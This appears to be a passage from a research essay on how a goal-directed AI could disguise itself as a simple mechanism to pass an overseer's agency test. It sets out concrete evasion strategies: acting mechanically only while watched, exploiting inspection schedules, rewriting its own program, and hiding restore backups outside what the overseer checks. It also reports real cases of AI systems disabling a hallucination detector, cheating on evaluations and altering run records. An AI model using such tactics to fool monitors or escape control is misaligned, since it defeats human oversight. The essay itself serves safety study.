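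An overseer who can read the system's code or memory is in a much better position, because the seed may be there. Alice is also vulnerable if her secret is found. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* explains that she normally has to share a secret with Bob beforehand to achieve the square-root law. In the proof by Bash and colleagues, the secret is the codebook, the only part of the system that Willie doesn't know. Noise from a physical source, such as thermal fluctuations in a circuit, has no seed to find, although an overseer might still wonder why a simple device needs it.

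### Radars that do less than their best

Engineers have studied a similar trade-off in cognitive radar, which adjusts its signals to perform as well as it can within its limits. An opponent who works out the radar's utility function, meaning what it is maximising, can predict and jam it. In *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) ask how much performance the radar must give up to hide that function.

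The opponent in their model probes the radar, for example by manoeuvring, and records its responses. The opponent then applies Sydney Afriat's theorem from economics, which gives the exact conditions under which a series of choices made under known budgets is consistent with maximising some utility function. The theorem also yields the set of utility functions that fit the choices. The radar's true utility function normally lies well inside this set. By responding slightly worse than it could, the radar can move its true utility function towards the edge, where it looks like a poor explanation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes the extent of masking by a coefficient that runs from 0, where the radar performs at its best, to 1, where its true utility function is on the edge.

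In the simulations of Pattanayak and colleagues, the opponent sent 50 probes, each with four components. The radar's performance loss rose with the extent of masking in every case, and they conclude that a small loss was enough to largely mask the strategy. The size of the loss depended heavily on the radar's utility function. A radar with a quadratic utility function had to depart from its best responses only about a tenth as much as one whose utility grew with the square root of its accuracy. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the same three researchers, covers a radar that hides its operating limits instead of its utility function. It does so by exceeding those limits, by an amount that also grows steadily with the extent of masking.

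These results look much more favourable to disguise than the corridor results, but the radar has an easier task. The system in the corridor tries to hide that it has any goal, whereas the radar only needs its own utility function to fit its responses badly. Another utility function may still fit them well, in which case the opponent would recognise that the radar has a goal but be wrong about which one.

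A further set of simulations comes closer to that problem. The opponent now measures the radar's responses with some error and runs a statistical test of whether the radar is maximising anything. Pattanayak and colleagues set the test's permitted rate of wrongly dismissing a cognitive radar at 5%, 10% or 20%. They report that a small sacrifice in performance again made such mistakes much more likely, and that the sacrifice needed was larger when the permitted rate was lower. In the limiting case, the radar's only objective is to defeat the test, and its best response is to send the same signal whatever the opponent does. This loses the most performance, and a one-line rule then describes the radar's behaviour completely.

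The opponent in these studies doesn't know that the radar might be masking its strategy. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest modeling the case where it does know as a game in which the opponent chooses its probes first and the radar responds, but they leave that to future work.

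## Acting mechanically while observed

To get a clear "device" verdict, a system has to follow a simple rule, as the circling triangle did, but circling doesn't bring the triangle any closer to a balloon. How much the system gives up in the long run depends on when the overseer is watching and whether the system knows when that is.

### When the system can tell that observation has ended

If the overseer stops watching after a while, the system only has to wait. With the discount of 0.1% per move from the corridor example, circling for 25 steps reduces the value of its goal by 2.5%, and circling for 1,000 steps reduces it by 63%. Without a discount or a deadline, the system loses only what it could have achieved in the meantime. Both waits are shorter than the delay from noise, which stretched a 100-step journey to 5,000 moves.

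The record ends before the system does anything revealing, so no way of scoring the record can help the overseer. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn that a system's MEG score can change with its circumstances.

They also prove that if a decision can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it provides at least as much evidence of aiming at the nearer outcome as at the distant one. Circling helps the triangle reach its balloon only through the verdict, so an overseer should find at least as much evidence that the triangle is pursuing the verdict "device" as that it is pursuing the balloon. This suggests which goal to look for, but it doesn't defeat the disguise, because the description "it circles" predicts the same moves.

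*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) mentions the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, and introduces a small grid world with the same structure. The agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shortcut across a tile that brings a punishment of 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, at random, and the agent can see when. The agent earns the most reward by taking the long path when watched and the shortcut otherwise. It gives up very little by doing this, because the long path also leads to the goal. But the agent hides only a forbidden method, whereas the circling triangle has to hide that it has any goal at all.

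Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models in a text version of this grid world. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini, for instance, averaged 28.1 points, while a model that avoided the tile only when watched could have scored about 40. The prompts showed only the grid and the possible moves and didn't mention a punishment, so the models had little reason to act differently when the supervisor was there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that understand how a test works.

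### When observation never ends

If the overseer records every step, a system that wants a balloon must eventually be recorded going to it. Whether this exposes the system depends on the scoring. The basic test of Orseau and colleagues assumes that a single description, "agent" or "device", holds from the first step to the last, so an early lead for "device" can offset later evidence for "agent". Circling for 25 steps puts "device" 19.47 nats ahead, and a direct walk to the magenta balloon reduces that lead by only 6.85 nats. If the scores simply add, the triangle could circle for 25 steps, make two such walks and still pass as a device. A tight loop of 100 steps would put "device" about 106 nats ahead, enough to offset fifteen walks.

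Statisticians know a milder form of this problem. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, compared two models that predict the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One uses only the previous character and the other uses the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, because it had less to learn, and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. After that the other model predicted better, but it didn't close the gap until about character 310,000. Until then, the standard Bayesian method kept relying on the simpler model, even though its predictions were now worse. Nobody planned this early lead, but a disguised system would build one on purpose.

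Van Erven and colleagues address this by including descriptions that change partway through. If we treat the circling run and the direct walk as two halves of one record, we can use their published code lengths to see what difference this makes.

| Description | Circling | Walk to balloon | Change | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device throughout | 18.01 | 18.16 | none | 36.2 |
| Agent throughout | 37.48 | 11.31 | none | 48.8 |
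| Device, then agent | 18.01 | 11.31 | about 4 | 33.3 |

The 4 nats specify when the change happens. If the record has about 50 steps and the change is equally likely at each, specifying the step takes ln 50, or 3.9 nats. With only the first two descriptions, the odds are about 300,000 to 1 for "device". If the overseer adds the third and gives all three equal prior weight, "device, then agent" gets about 95% of the posterior probability.

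Adding the two runs is only an approximation, because the models carry over what they learned. If the triangle circles in a tight loop, it meets each of four contexts about six times and turns every time. When it then walks straight ahead in one of those contexts, the device table gives the first such move a probability of 1/10, compared with 1/4 for a fresh table. The agent description has a similar problem, because the circling suggests a high error rate but the walk contains no errors. Both unchanging descriptions would probably be longer than the table shows.

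The third description could also do worse. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, point out that in a switching model the later part usually learns from the earlier data too. To get the 33.3 nats, an overseer has to start the agent part afresh, without using the data from the circling.

The result also depends on how likely the overseer thinks a change is. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) sets the probability of changing models at step *t* to 1/*t*. With two models and 25 steps in each half, encoding the change under that prior takes about 7.8 nats. This brings the changing description to 37.1 nats, slightly longer than "device". One more direct walk would make the changing description shorter by about 5 nats.

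This prior limits credit much more effectively. Veness and colleagues prove that describing a record of *n* steps with *m* changes among *N* models adds at most (*m* + 1)(ln *N* + ln *n*) nats to its description length under the chosen models. For one change between two models, this bound is 15 nats for a record of 1,000 steps and 29 nats for a record of a million. Under the basic test, a million steps of circling would receive more than a million nats of credit.

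Van der Pas and Grünwald need to consider changes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for their purposes. This shortcut would work badly for an overseer, because if a system dropped its routine at step 600, the model would have to place the change at step 512 or 1,024.

A system under continuous observation can therefore benefit from circling first, even if the overseer allows for a change in its behavior. A single short walk provides about as many bits of evidence as it takes to describe the change, so the triangle may reach one balloon before the overseer judges it to be an agent. If its goal requires many such walks, the triangle has to give up the goal or find a simple rule that also serves that goal.

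### Agents that change their minds

Allowing for change matters even when a system hides nothing. The triangle that turned away from one balloon and went to another wasn't following any simple rule, but Orseau and colleagues' test classified it as a device until they used a richer agent model, in which the goal could change. If the model allows only one fixed goal, much of such a route counts as a series of mistakes, whichever balloon is the goal.

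For the richer model, Orseau and colleagues borrowed the switching technique of Veness and colleagues. After step *t*, the agent keeps its goal with probability *t*/(*t* + 1) and otherwise redraws it from the starting weights. Encoding a change to a particular one of the four balloons after 20 steps takes ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats. If the goal never changes, allowing for a change adds at most ln(*t* + 1), which is 3.9 nats after 50 steps. Both are small compared with the 61.8 nats that the richer model saved.

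People seem to interpret movement in much the same way. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible destinations, and asked which one it was heading for. In one animation the dot went around an obstacle, ignoring a gap that led straight to destination B, then turned towards B after all. The volunteers quickly switched their answer to B. A model with a single fixed goal can explain such a path only as noise. Of the models they compared, the one that let the goal change matched the volunteers' answers best.

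A single fixed goal also describes real animals poorly. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) analysed the movements of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. With one goal, the model gave the mice's moves an average log-probability of −0.87, compared with −1.39 for guessing among four moves. With three goals, which they interpret as finding water, going home and exploring, the average rose to −0.65. Over 500 steps, the gain from using three goals instead of one adds up to about 110 nats.

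Those figures may overstate how well the method predicts moves, because the network that assigns the goals receives the current move as part of its input, which gives it some information about the move it helps predict. But an earlier method that also lets goals change reached −0.73 on the same data, so this probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Orseau and colleagues used a model that allows changes between goals but has no phase in which the system acts mechanically. An overseer using it would recognise the triangle that changed goals, but would still need the "device, then agent" description for a triangle that circles mechanically before it acts as an agent.

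### Inspections at unpredictable times

Intermittent observation is much like observation that ends, if the system knows the schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied air monitoring under the United States Clean Air Act, which at some sites takes place only one day in six, on a published schedule. Satellite data showed significantly worse air on the other five days. Zou attributes this to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the rules. A system that did the same would have to act mechanically only one day in six and could continue indefinitely. The satellites revealed the pattern because they also covered the unmonitored days.

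If inspections are unannounced, the system risks exposure every time it pursues its goal. Suppose the overseer inspects a random sixth of all periods and permanently stops the triangle after seeing it walk to a balloon once. The triangle will make five unobserved walks on average before the overseer catches it, and it has a 16% chance of making ten in a row unobserved.

Leike and colleagues suggest inspecting a system at random so that it always has an incentive to behave as if the supervisor were present. They compare this to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates always feel watched. The idea should work in their grid world, because if the agent couldn't see the supervisor, taking the shortcut would bring an average punishment of 15 points, far more than a slightly shorter route is worth. In general, a system benefits from a forbidden act if the gain is greater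 than the probability of inspection times the loss from getting caught. Inspecting 1% of periods therefore deters a system only if it stands to lose at least a hundred times what it would gain from the act.

The circling triangle has much less to lose. If the inspections never end and it always circles, it never reaches a balloon, so it loses nothing by being stopped. It does better to go for a balloon at once and risk being seen. Random inspections would then expose the triangle but not keep it circling. They can keep it circling if it expects them to end eventually, or if the overseer lets it have something else it values.

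If an overseer saw only circling in five inspections, "device" would have a combined lead of about 97 nats. Seeing the triangle walk to a balloon in a sixth would reduce that lead by about 7. An overseer who pooled the inspections would therefore still favor "device", while one who scored each inspection separately, or allowed for a change in behavior, would notice the walk to the balloon.

All this assumes that the system can't tell when someone is inspecting it. If it picks up even weak clues, it can stop acting mechanically when inspection seems less likely.

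### Rules worked out in advance

A system might not need to stop pursuing its goal while observed if a reactive rule can serve that goal. It could plan everything beforehand, store the right response to each situation in a table, and then look up its moves. It would then really be a mechanism that does no planning, but it would pass as one only if the table were short.

Suppose the triangle works out the 36-step route to the blue balloon and stores one move for each square. Listing those moves takes 36 × ln 4, or 49.9 nats. Describing the triangle by its goal takes 5.0 nats, including the allowance for possible errors, plus 0.7 for each step at which two moves are equally good. Even with a tie at every step, the goal description would take only 30 nats. The test therefore classifies the triangle as an agent. Orseau and colleagues would say the same of AlphaGo's policy network, where the difference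 in length between the two descriptions is vastly larger.

Repetition can reverse this result. Suppose the route has ten ties and the triangle always resolves them the same way. The table records each choice only once, but the goal doesn't determine which of two equally good moves the triangle makes, so the agent description needs another 6.9 nats for every walk. By the seventh walk, the agent description takes about 55 nats, while the table still takes 49.9. The triangle now passes as a device without taking a longer route, since the alternatives were no shorter.

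This disguise works only if the overseer's device models can specify a move for every square, which the 24-context table of Orseau and colleagues can't do. It also requires an agent model too narrow to combine a goal with fixed habits, because a description containing the goal and ten such habits would take only about 14 nats.

A thermostat's task is too simple for the test to distinguish an agent from a mechanism. There are two situations, too cold and warm enough, and two responses, heating on and heating off, which makes four possible tables. If the overseer weights the tables equally and allows for errors, describing a hundred correct responses with a table takes ln 4 + ln 101, or 6.0 nats. If the overseer also considers four possible goals, describing the same responses with the goal of keeping the room warm also takes 6.0 nats. A longer record adds equally to both descriptions, so a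 system that wants a warm room can pursue that goal openly and the odds will stay even.

Some goals fall between these extremes because a simple rule happens to serve them. The wall-following triangle easily passed as a device. If a balloon is beside the wall, a triangle that wants it can follow the wall until it gets there. If this takes 60 steps instead of 20, the delay reduces the balloon's value by about 4% at the discount used earlier. But if someone moves the balloon to the middle of the room, the triangle must either keep following the wall and miss it or break its rule.

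The goals that a system can pursue while disguised by a simple rule are therefore mostly ones that need few different responses and stable surroundings. It could keep a tank full, or run an errand that always follows the same route if the overseer's agent models leave out habits. It could not win at Go, because no short rule plays well, or reach a balloon that someone keeps moving. It could hide goals like the last two behind a simple rule only by putting them off until nobody is watching.

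## Whether a goal-directed system would rewrite itself to pass

A goal-directed system can delay pursuing its goal without changing its program, by behaving mechanically until the overseer leaves. It could also replace its program with a mechanical rule. Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates its own future, and the best-known argument on the subject suggests that it would be reluctant to change its goal at all.

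### Why a system would keep its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system considering a new goal has to judge the change by its current goal, and a future self with a different goal will usually do worse by that standard. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same argument, he imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books, after which the agent would work against its original goals.

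The talk also gives three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the system for the time its stored utility function has the value zero. Storing the utility function might take so many resources that the system would benefit from deleting parts it never expects to use. A change that others can see may also lead them to treat the system better. For example, a system that visibly makes itself want revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, may deter attackers. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman.

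Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proof. His agent chooses an action and its next policy together, picking the pair with the highest expected utility, and it changes its policy only for a strict gain. Such an agent never changes its policy. For a change to be a strict gain, the new policy would have to be worth more than the old one after at least one possible observation, which means it would have to choose a better pair at that point. This is impossible because the old policy always chooses the best pair.

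The proof assumes that nothing in the environment can read or write the agent's program. An overseer who inspects programs would violate that assumption.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues show that the result depends on how an agent calculates an action's value. In the table, *u* and π are the agent's current utility function and policy, and *u*′ and π′ are the ones its next action would install. *V* is the value of everything after the next step, γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over what the agent might observe.

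| Agent | Value of an action | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′ + γ*V*^π] | Seeks an easier goal |
| Ignorant | E[*u* + γ*V*^π] | Indifferent |
| Realistic | E[*u* + γ*V*^π′] | Accepts only changes that cost its current goal nothing |

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. According to their Theorem 14, it can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always equals 1. Each step is worth at most 1, so no policy can score more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.1% per move (γ = 0.999), this total is 1,000, whereas reaching a balloon once is worth at most 1.

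An ignorant agent judges the future by its current goal, but it assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore ignores any new policy when it calculates a plan's value, so two plans that differ only in the policy they install have the same value to it (Theorem 15). Such an agent might install any policy, including one that ruins its performance.

A realistic agent also uses its current goal, but takes into account that the new policy will choose its later actions. By Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original goal. To see why, suppose the current policy chooses the best action, including the best choice of next policy. Installing a policy that would choose badly after some observation would be worth less than making the same move and keeping the original policy, because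 the agent gives every observation some probability. The best action therefore installs a policy that also chooses well, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after that.

The chess player that used a bug to set its utility to the maximum was hedonistic. A realistic player would leave its utility function alone, because it would foresee that a future self satisfied with any result would win fewer games. It might still tamper with the program that reports the score, since the theorem doesn't cover that kind of tampering. By the same reasoning, a realistic system that wanted the verdict "device" might tamper with the overseer's record.

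Many learning algorithms don't fit the description of a realistic agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that model-free learners, which don't predict the consequences of their actions, fail to evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Q-learning doesn't predict how a modification will affect its later policy. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether systems like these would preserve their goals.

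A hedonistic agent could even become a device by accident. Once every action has the same value, it might repeat a single move forever, and the agency test would correctly classify it as a device. It might also choose moves at random. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, it would act only to survive and keep its new utility function, and could then be a dangerous agent.

### Why acting works as well as rewriting

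Theorem 16 concerns how well a new policy serves the old goal, so the new policy doesn't have to look like an agent's. If a short reactive rule would serve the goal as well as planning, a realistic agent may install the rule. Hibbard's agent would keep its program in that case, because it rewrites itself only when the new program would do strictly better.

However, Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent never needs to rewrite itself to get the best result. For any plan that involves rewriting, some policy makes the same moves after the same observations without rewriting. Every course of events in the world then has the same probability under both, so both have the same value.

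Suppose the triangle replaces its program with a circling rule for 25 steps, then restores the old program and walks 20 steps to a balloon. With the usual discount, the balloon is worth 0.999⁴⁵, or 0.956, at the start. The triangle could instead keep its program, choose to circle for 25 steps and then make the same walk. The balloon would still be worth 0.956, and the verdict would be the same because the record would be the same.

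An agent therefore gains nothing by rewriting itself to pass a purely behavioural test, at least if it has unlimited computation and never makes mistakes. Rewriting can easily make its plan less valuable. If the triangle permanently installed the circling rule, the value of its plan would fall from 0.956 to zero. A realistic agent would recognise this loss, but an ignorant one would not.

### When the overseer can see the program

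These results assume that the agent's utility and observations may depend on its moves in the world, but not on which policies it installs. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption modification-independence and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

An overseer who reads the system's code or examines its internal activity breaks the assumption. The system observes the overseer's decision to release or stop it, and that decision now depends on the system's program. The overseer can treat two systems with identical records differently, so a system may do better by rewriting itself than by acting.

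Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that a system can sometimes serve its goal by changing it, because the change itself brings the benefit. If only the new behaviour helped, the system could adopt that behaviour and keep its goal. They imagine a villain with a neuroscanner who threatens to shoot you, and to destroy everything you value, unless you change what you want. Changing a goal helps in this way only if other agents can at least partly observe the change and their reaction matters to the system.

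Suppose the triangle's balloon is beside a wall. Circling for 25 steps and then walking to the balloon is worth 0.956 if the overseer doesn't find the planner in the triangle's program. Following the wall to the balloon takes 60 steps and is worth 0.942. If the overseer has probability *p* of finding the planner and stopping the triangle, the first plan is worth only (1 − *p*) × 0.956. The triangle would do better to replace its planner with a bare wall-following rule if *p* is more than about 1.5%.

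The overseer might not need to open the program. If a system responds more slowly or uses more power when planning is difficult, its program has effects that an outsider can measure. These effects would also break the assumption, although a system might be able to hide them by answering at a constant speed.

Some environments can change an agent's program as well as read it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose only aim is to keep its original code. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's code for one time step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent considers this sufficiently likely, it never takes the action again, so it never finds out if the deletions have stopped. Similarly, a system that expected an overseer to delete it for keeping a planner might remove the planner and never learn that the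 inspections had ended.

### Effort, slips and commitments

Rewriting itself might benefit a goal-directed system for other reasons. These reasons are inferences from what the theorems leave out, and nobody has proved that real systems would act on them.

One reason for a system to rewrite itself is to save effort. A system that merely acts like a device has to work out at every step what a device would do and whether the overseer is still watching, while a simple rule only has to respond to its input. Everitt and colleagues mention that a rewrite may save computation while leaving behaviour nearly the same. Their agents gain nothing from this because computation uses no resources in the model, but it does in a real system.

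A system that is still pursuing its goal may also slip. If there is a 0.1% chance at each step that the triangle will head for the balloon too soon, the chance of at least one slip in 1,000 steps is 63%. A circling rule has no such tendency. The rule's advantage is small against a test that only adds up code lengths, but matters more if the overseer looks at each departure from circling separately.

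A rewrite can also serve as a commitment. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI no longer has a reason to reward her, so she doesn't believe the promise. But she might believe it if the AI visibly changed its utility function so that breaking its word would lower its own utility. They add that people who know a system can make such a change may see its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

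An overseer could be in Alice's position. Suppose the triangle wants both the red balloon and the blue one, and the overseer will release it only if it can't go for the blue one. The triangle could still get the red one by visibly removing its interest in the blue one, and it would remain an agent. But if the overseer would release only a device, the triangle would have to install a rule that happened to lead to the red balloon.

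Limited reasoning also makes rewriting riskier. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose initial choice may fall short of the best by up to ε in expected discounted utility. By step *t*, its modified policy may lose as much as

min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The first term grows because of discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1) · δ at the start, so a small error measured at the start can correspond to a very large loss later. The second term is the most the agent could lose. If the discount is 0.1% per step and ε is 0.01 (a hundred-thousandth of the maximum utility of 1,000), the bound reaches that maximum after about 11,500 steps. An agent that never rewrites itself and stays within ε of the best choice at every step doesn't deteriorate in this way.

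Tětek and colleagues find that mistaken beliefs are less dangerous than mistaken choices. If an agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, its losses are bounded and don't grow with time. A system that misunderstood the agency test might therefore choose a poor disguise, while one that planned imperfectly might erase its own goal. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often either outcome would occur.

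### A fixed rule that still serves the goal

The wall-following triangle could delete its planner and still reach its balloon. A system with a precomputed table could do the same, although a long table might not pass the test. Once the rule is in place, the system no longer needs the stored goal, so deleting it may also save space. This resembles Omohundro's exception for utility functions that take a lot of resources to store.

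A system that deletes its planner loses the ability to adapt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will move the balloon away from the wall, and that a planner would still reach it in about the same time. The wall-following rule is then worth 0.85 instead of 0.942, and deleting the planner is worthwhile only if the overseer would find it more than 11% of the time, rather than 1.5%. A system therefore has more reason to keep its planner if it expects its surroundings to change.

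A purely behavioural test gives the triangle no reason to give up its planner. It can keep the planner and follow the wall, then leave the wall if the balloon moves.

Theorem 16 covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce, and an overseer might be able to use this limitation. A rewritten policy may respond badly in other histories without reducing the value of the plan. If the overseer took over the controls for a few moves, the triangle might end up in a situation its rule was never meant to handle. A hidden planner could then work out a new route to the balloon, while a bare rule would give its usual response. However, a planner that recognised the test could still imitate the rule.

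### A temporary rule with a way back

The triangle could also install a circling rule and arrange for its old program to return. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, the circling rule would select itself as the next policy for 25 steps and then select the original program. The instruction to switch back would be part of the rule, so an overseer would find it by reading the whole rule or see its effect by continuing to watch.

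But the part that restores the agent could be outside the rule, in a separate file, on another machine, or with a person who has agreed to reinstall the program later. Omohundro suggests that a system barred from editing its source code could build an interpreted layer on top and edit that instead, or build a proxy agent. An overseer who checked only the source code would miss both.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, only the agent can change its utility function, so nothing outside the agent can restore it. But Tětek and colleagues point out that if an agent is part of its environment, there may be no clear definition of self-modification.

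A temporary rewrite helps the system only if the overseer is less likely to find the part that restores the planner than to find the original planner. Suppose an inspection has a 20% chance of finding a planner in the running program but never covers the stored files, and a backup in those files has a 95% chance of surviving and working.

| What the triangle does | What the overseer inspects | Value of the plan |
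|---|---|---|
| Keeps its planner running | Running program | 0.76 |
| Installs a temporary rule and a backup | Running program | 0.91 |
| Installs a temporary rule and a backup | Program and stored files | 0.73 |

In the last row, the overseer also has a 20% chance of finding the backup. Rewriting then no longer has an advantage, because the triangle runs the same risk of detection and might also lose its backup.

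The system's size could be another clue. A table with one of four moves for each of the 24 contexts takes only 48 bits. If a supposed wall-follower stores much more than that, an overseer would want to know why. Checking the size wouldn't help if the backup were on another machine, or if the device had legitimate uses for the extra memory.

Miller and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which an AI adopts a new goal but hides a computer virus near its code to restore the old goal later. The restoration has to be involuntary, because by then the AI will prefer its new goal. They expect AIs that change their goals to spend resources searching for such viruses. A system that temporarily became a device would be easier to restore, since it would have no goal to protect and so no reason to search for the backup or resist it.

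Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that checking how a self-modifying system behaves now doesn't certify the policies it will produce later. They want overseers to consider the whole learning system, including the part that decides which changes to accept. Their main concern is whether people can still correct such a system, but the argument applies to temporary devices too. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) similarly assesses self-modifications by the whole range of predictors they can reach. For the circling triangle, that range includes its old program as long as anything can reinstall it.

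### A permanent rule with nothing left behind

If the triangle installs a circling rule that always chooses itself, and no backup exists anywhere, it has abandoned its goal, so the verdict "device" is true. A realistic agent wouldn't normally do this to pass the test, because a triangle that only circles couldn't use the freedom it gained.

A goal-directed system might rewrite itself to pass if someone else would then achieve its goal. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything except some default action. The name recalls Ring and Orseau's "simpleton", an agent that always does the same thing. A utility maximiser would accept the offer if it believed the reward would follow. If the offer turned out to be false, the agent would get very little and could no longer do anything about it.

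Suppose the overseer promises to bring the triangle its balloon immediately if it becomes a device. The triangle can already expect 0.956 from circling and then walking to the balloon, so it should accept only if it is at least 95.6% confident that the overseer will keep the promise. If the overseer offers ten balloons, each worth 1, the triangle needs only about 10% confidence to give up pursuing balloons in order to get them.

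A permanent rewrite could also suit a system whose goal concerned its own program, as in Omohundro's example of a utility function that rewards its own removal. Otherwise the rewrite would probably be a mistake. An ignorant agent might install the circling rule because it expected to keep choosing its own moves afterwards, and an imperfect planner might install it because the loss was too far in the future to affect its decision.

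## What self-modifying and test-aware AI systems have been seen to do

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies a description-length agency test to a self-modifying system. Orseau and colleagues tested a triangle that couldn't rewrite anything and whose moves were dictated by a person. The evidence from real AI systems is therefore indirect. A disguised system would need to change itself in a way that defeats a detector and to recognise when someone is testing it. Researchers have observed both abilities, but nobody has reported a system using either to look like a device.

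### A coding agent that stopped writing its markers

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help, which is hardly ever possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with testing. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent edits its own program, and the system scores the new variant on programming tasks. Variants that can still edit code go into an archive. The system then picks an agent from the archive to edit itself next, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The language model never changes. Over 80 rounds, the best score on one set of tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

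Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a different problem. When its input was very long, the language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, it was imitating a tool call.

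Each variant attempted three programming tasks. It earned one point on a task if no hallucinations were detected, and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking code from it.

The system ran for 150 rounds and produced two promising variants. Node 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging, so that the logs showed more reliably whether a tool had run, and had then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Node 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had stopped writing the markers, so the detector could not catch invented results, which the model could still produce.

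The edit replaced the markers with a more structured record of the same information, and a comment in the code described it that way. A reader who didn't know how the detector worked might have dismissed it as routine tidying. But the archive keeps every variant's ancestry and edits, so Zhang and colleagues could find the change.

### Selected and intended gaming

This result does not require an intention to deceive, or even knowledge that a detector exists. Suppose that one edit in a hundred breaks the detector by accident. The chance of at least one such edit in 150 rounds is 78%. The variant that contains it gets a high score, so the system is more likely to choose it as a parent, and its descendants inherit the broken detector. We can call this selected gaming, because the modification survives because of its effect on the score, whatever first produced it. In intended gaming, a system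 makes the modification because it expects that effect.

Zhang and colleagues found, however, that this kind of gaming happened more often when they didn't hide the checking code. Being able to read the code shouldn't affect the rate of blind accidents, so accident probably isn't the whole explanation, and the language model that proposed the edits apparently made some use of what it read. This falls well short of showing a plan to deceive anyone. A model that has to reduce the number of detected hallucinations, and can see how the detector counts them, may simply treat lowering the count as the task. Zhang and colleagues don't give rates for the two conditions, so it is hard to judge how much difference the visible code made.

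According to *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a stronger case would require the model to keep a deceptive objective throughout testing, even when its prompts and the test conditions changed. The study of node 114 offers no evidence of that.

Language models that don't rewrite themselves also cheat on tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports a study in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each. All five broke the rules in some runs, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. More capable models didn't cheat more often than weaker ones. When asked afterwards, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. UK AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may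 have missed some cases.

UK AISI doesn't think these models were trying to deceive anyone. But some of them reasoned about whether an action would count as cheating and then did it anyway, which is hard to call an accident. A model may intend to get a result by a forbidden route without intending the overseer to believe anything false. Disguise requires an intention to mislead the overseer, or a selection process that produces the same behaviour without that intention.

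If the detector had relied on something else, the Darwin Gödel Machine would probably have favoured a different variant. The whole process may therefore count as an agent under the causal definition of agency, even if node 114 itself had no aim involving the detector.

The location of the detector also mattered. Lin, Deng and colleagues argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that a safeguard built into the part of a system that rewrites itself becomes one more thing to optimise. Zhang and colleagues kept the checking code out of the agent's reach, but the markers it relied on were in the agent's own program. An agency test would have the same weakness if the system kept the record of its own behaviour. This is a practical concern. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own run records.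 The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

### Side effects of self-modification

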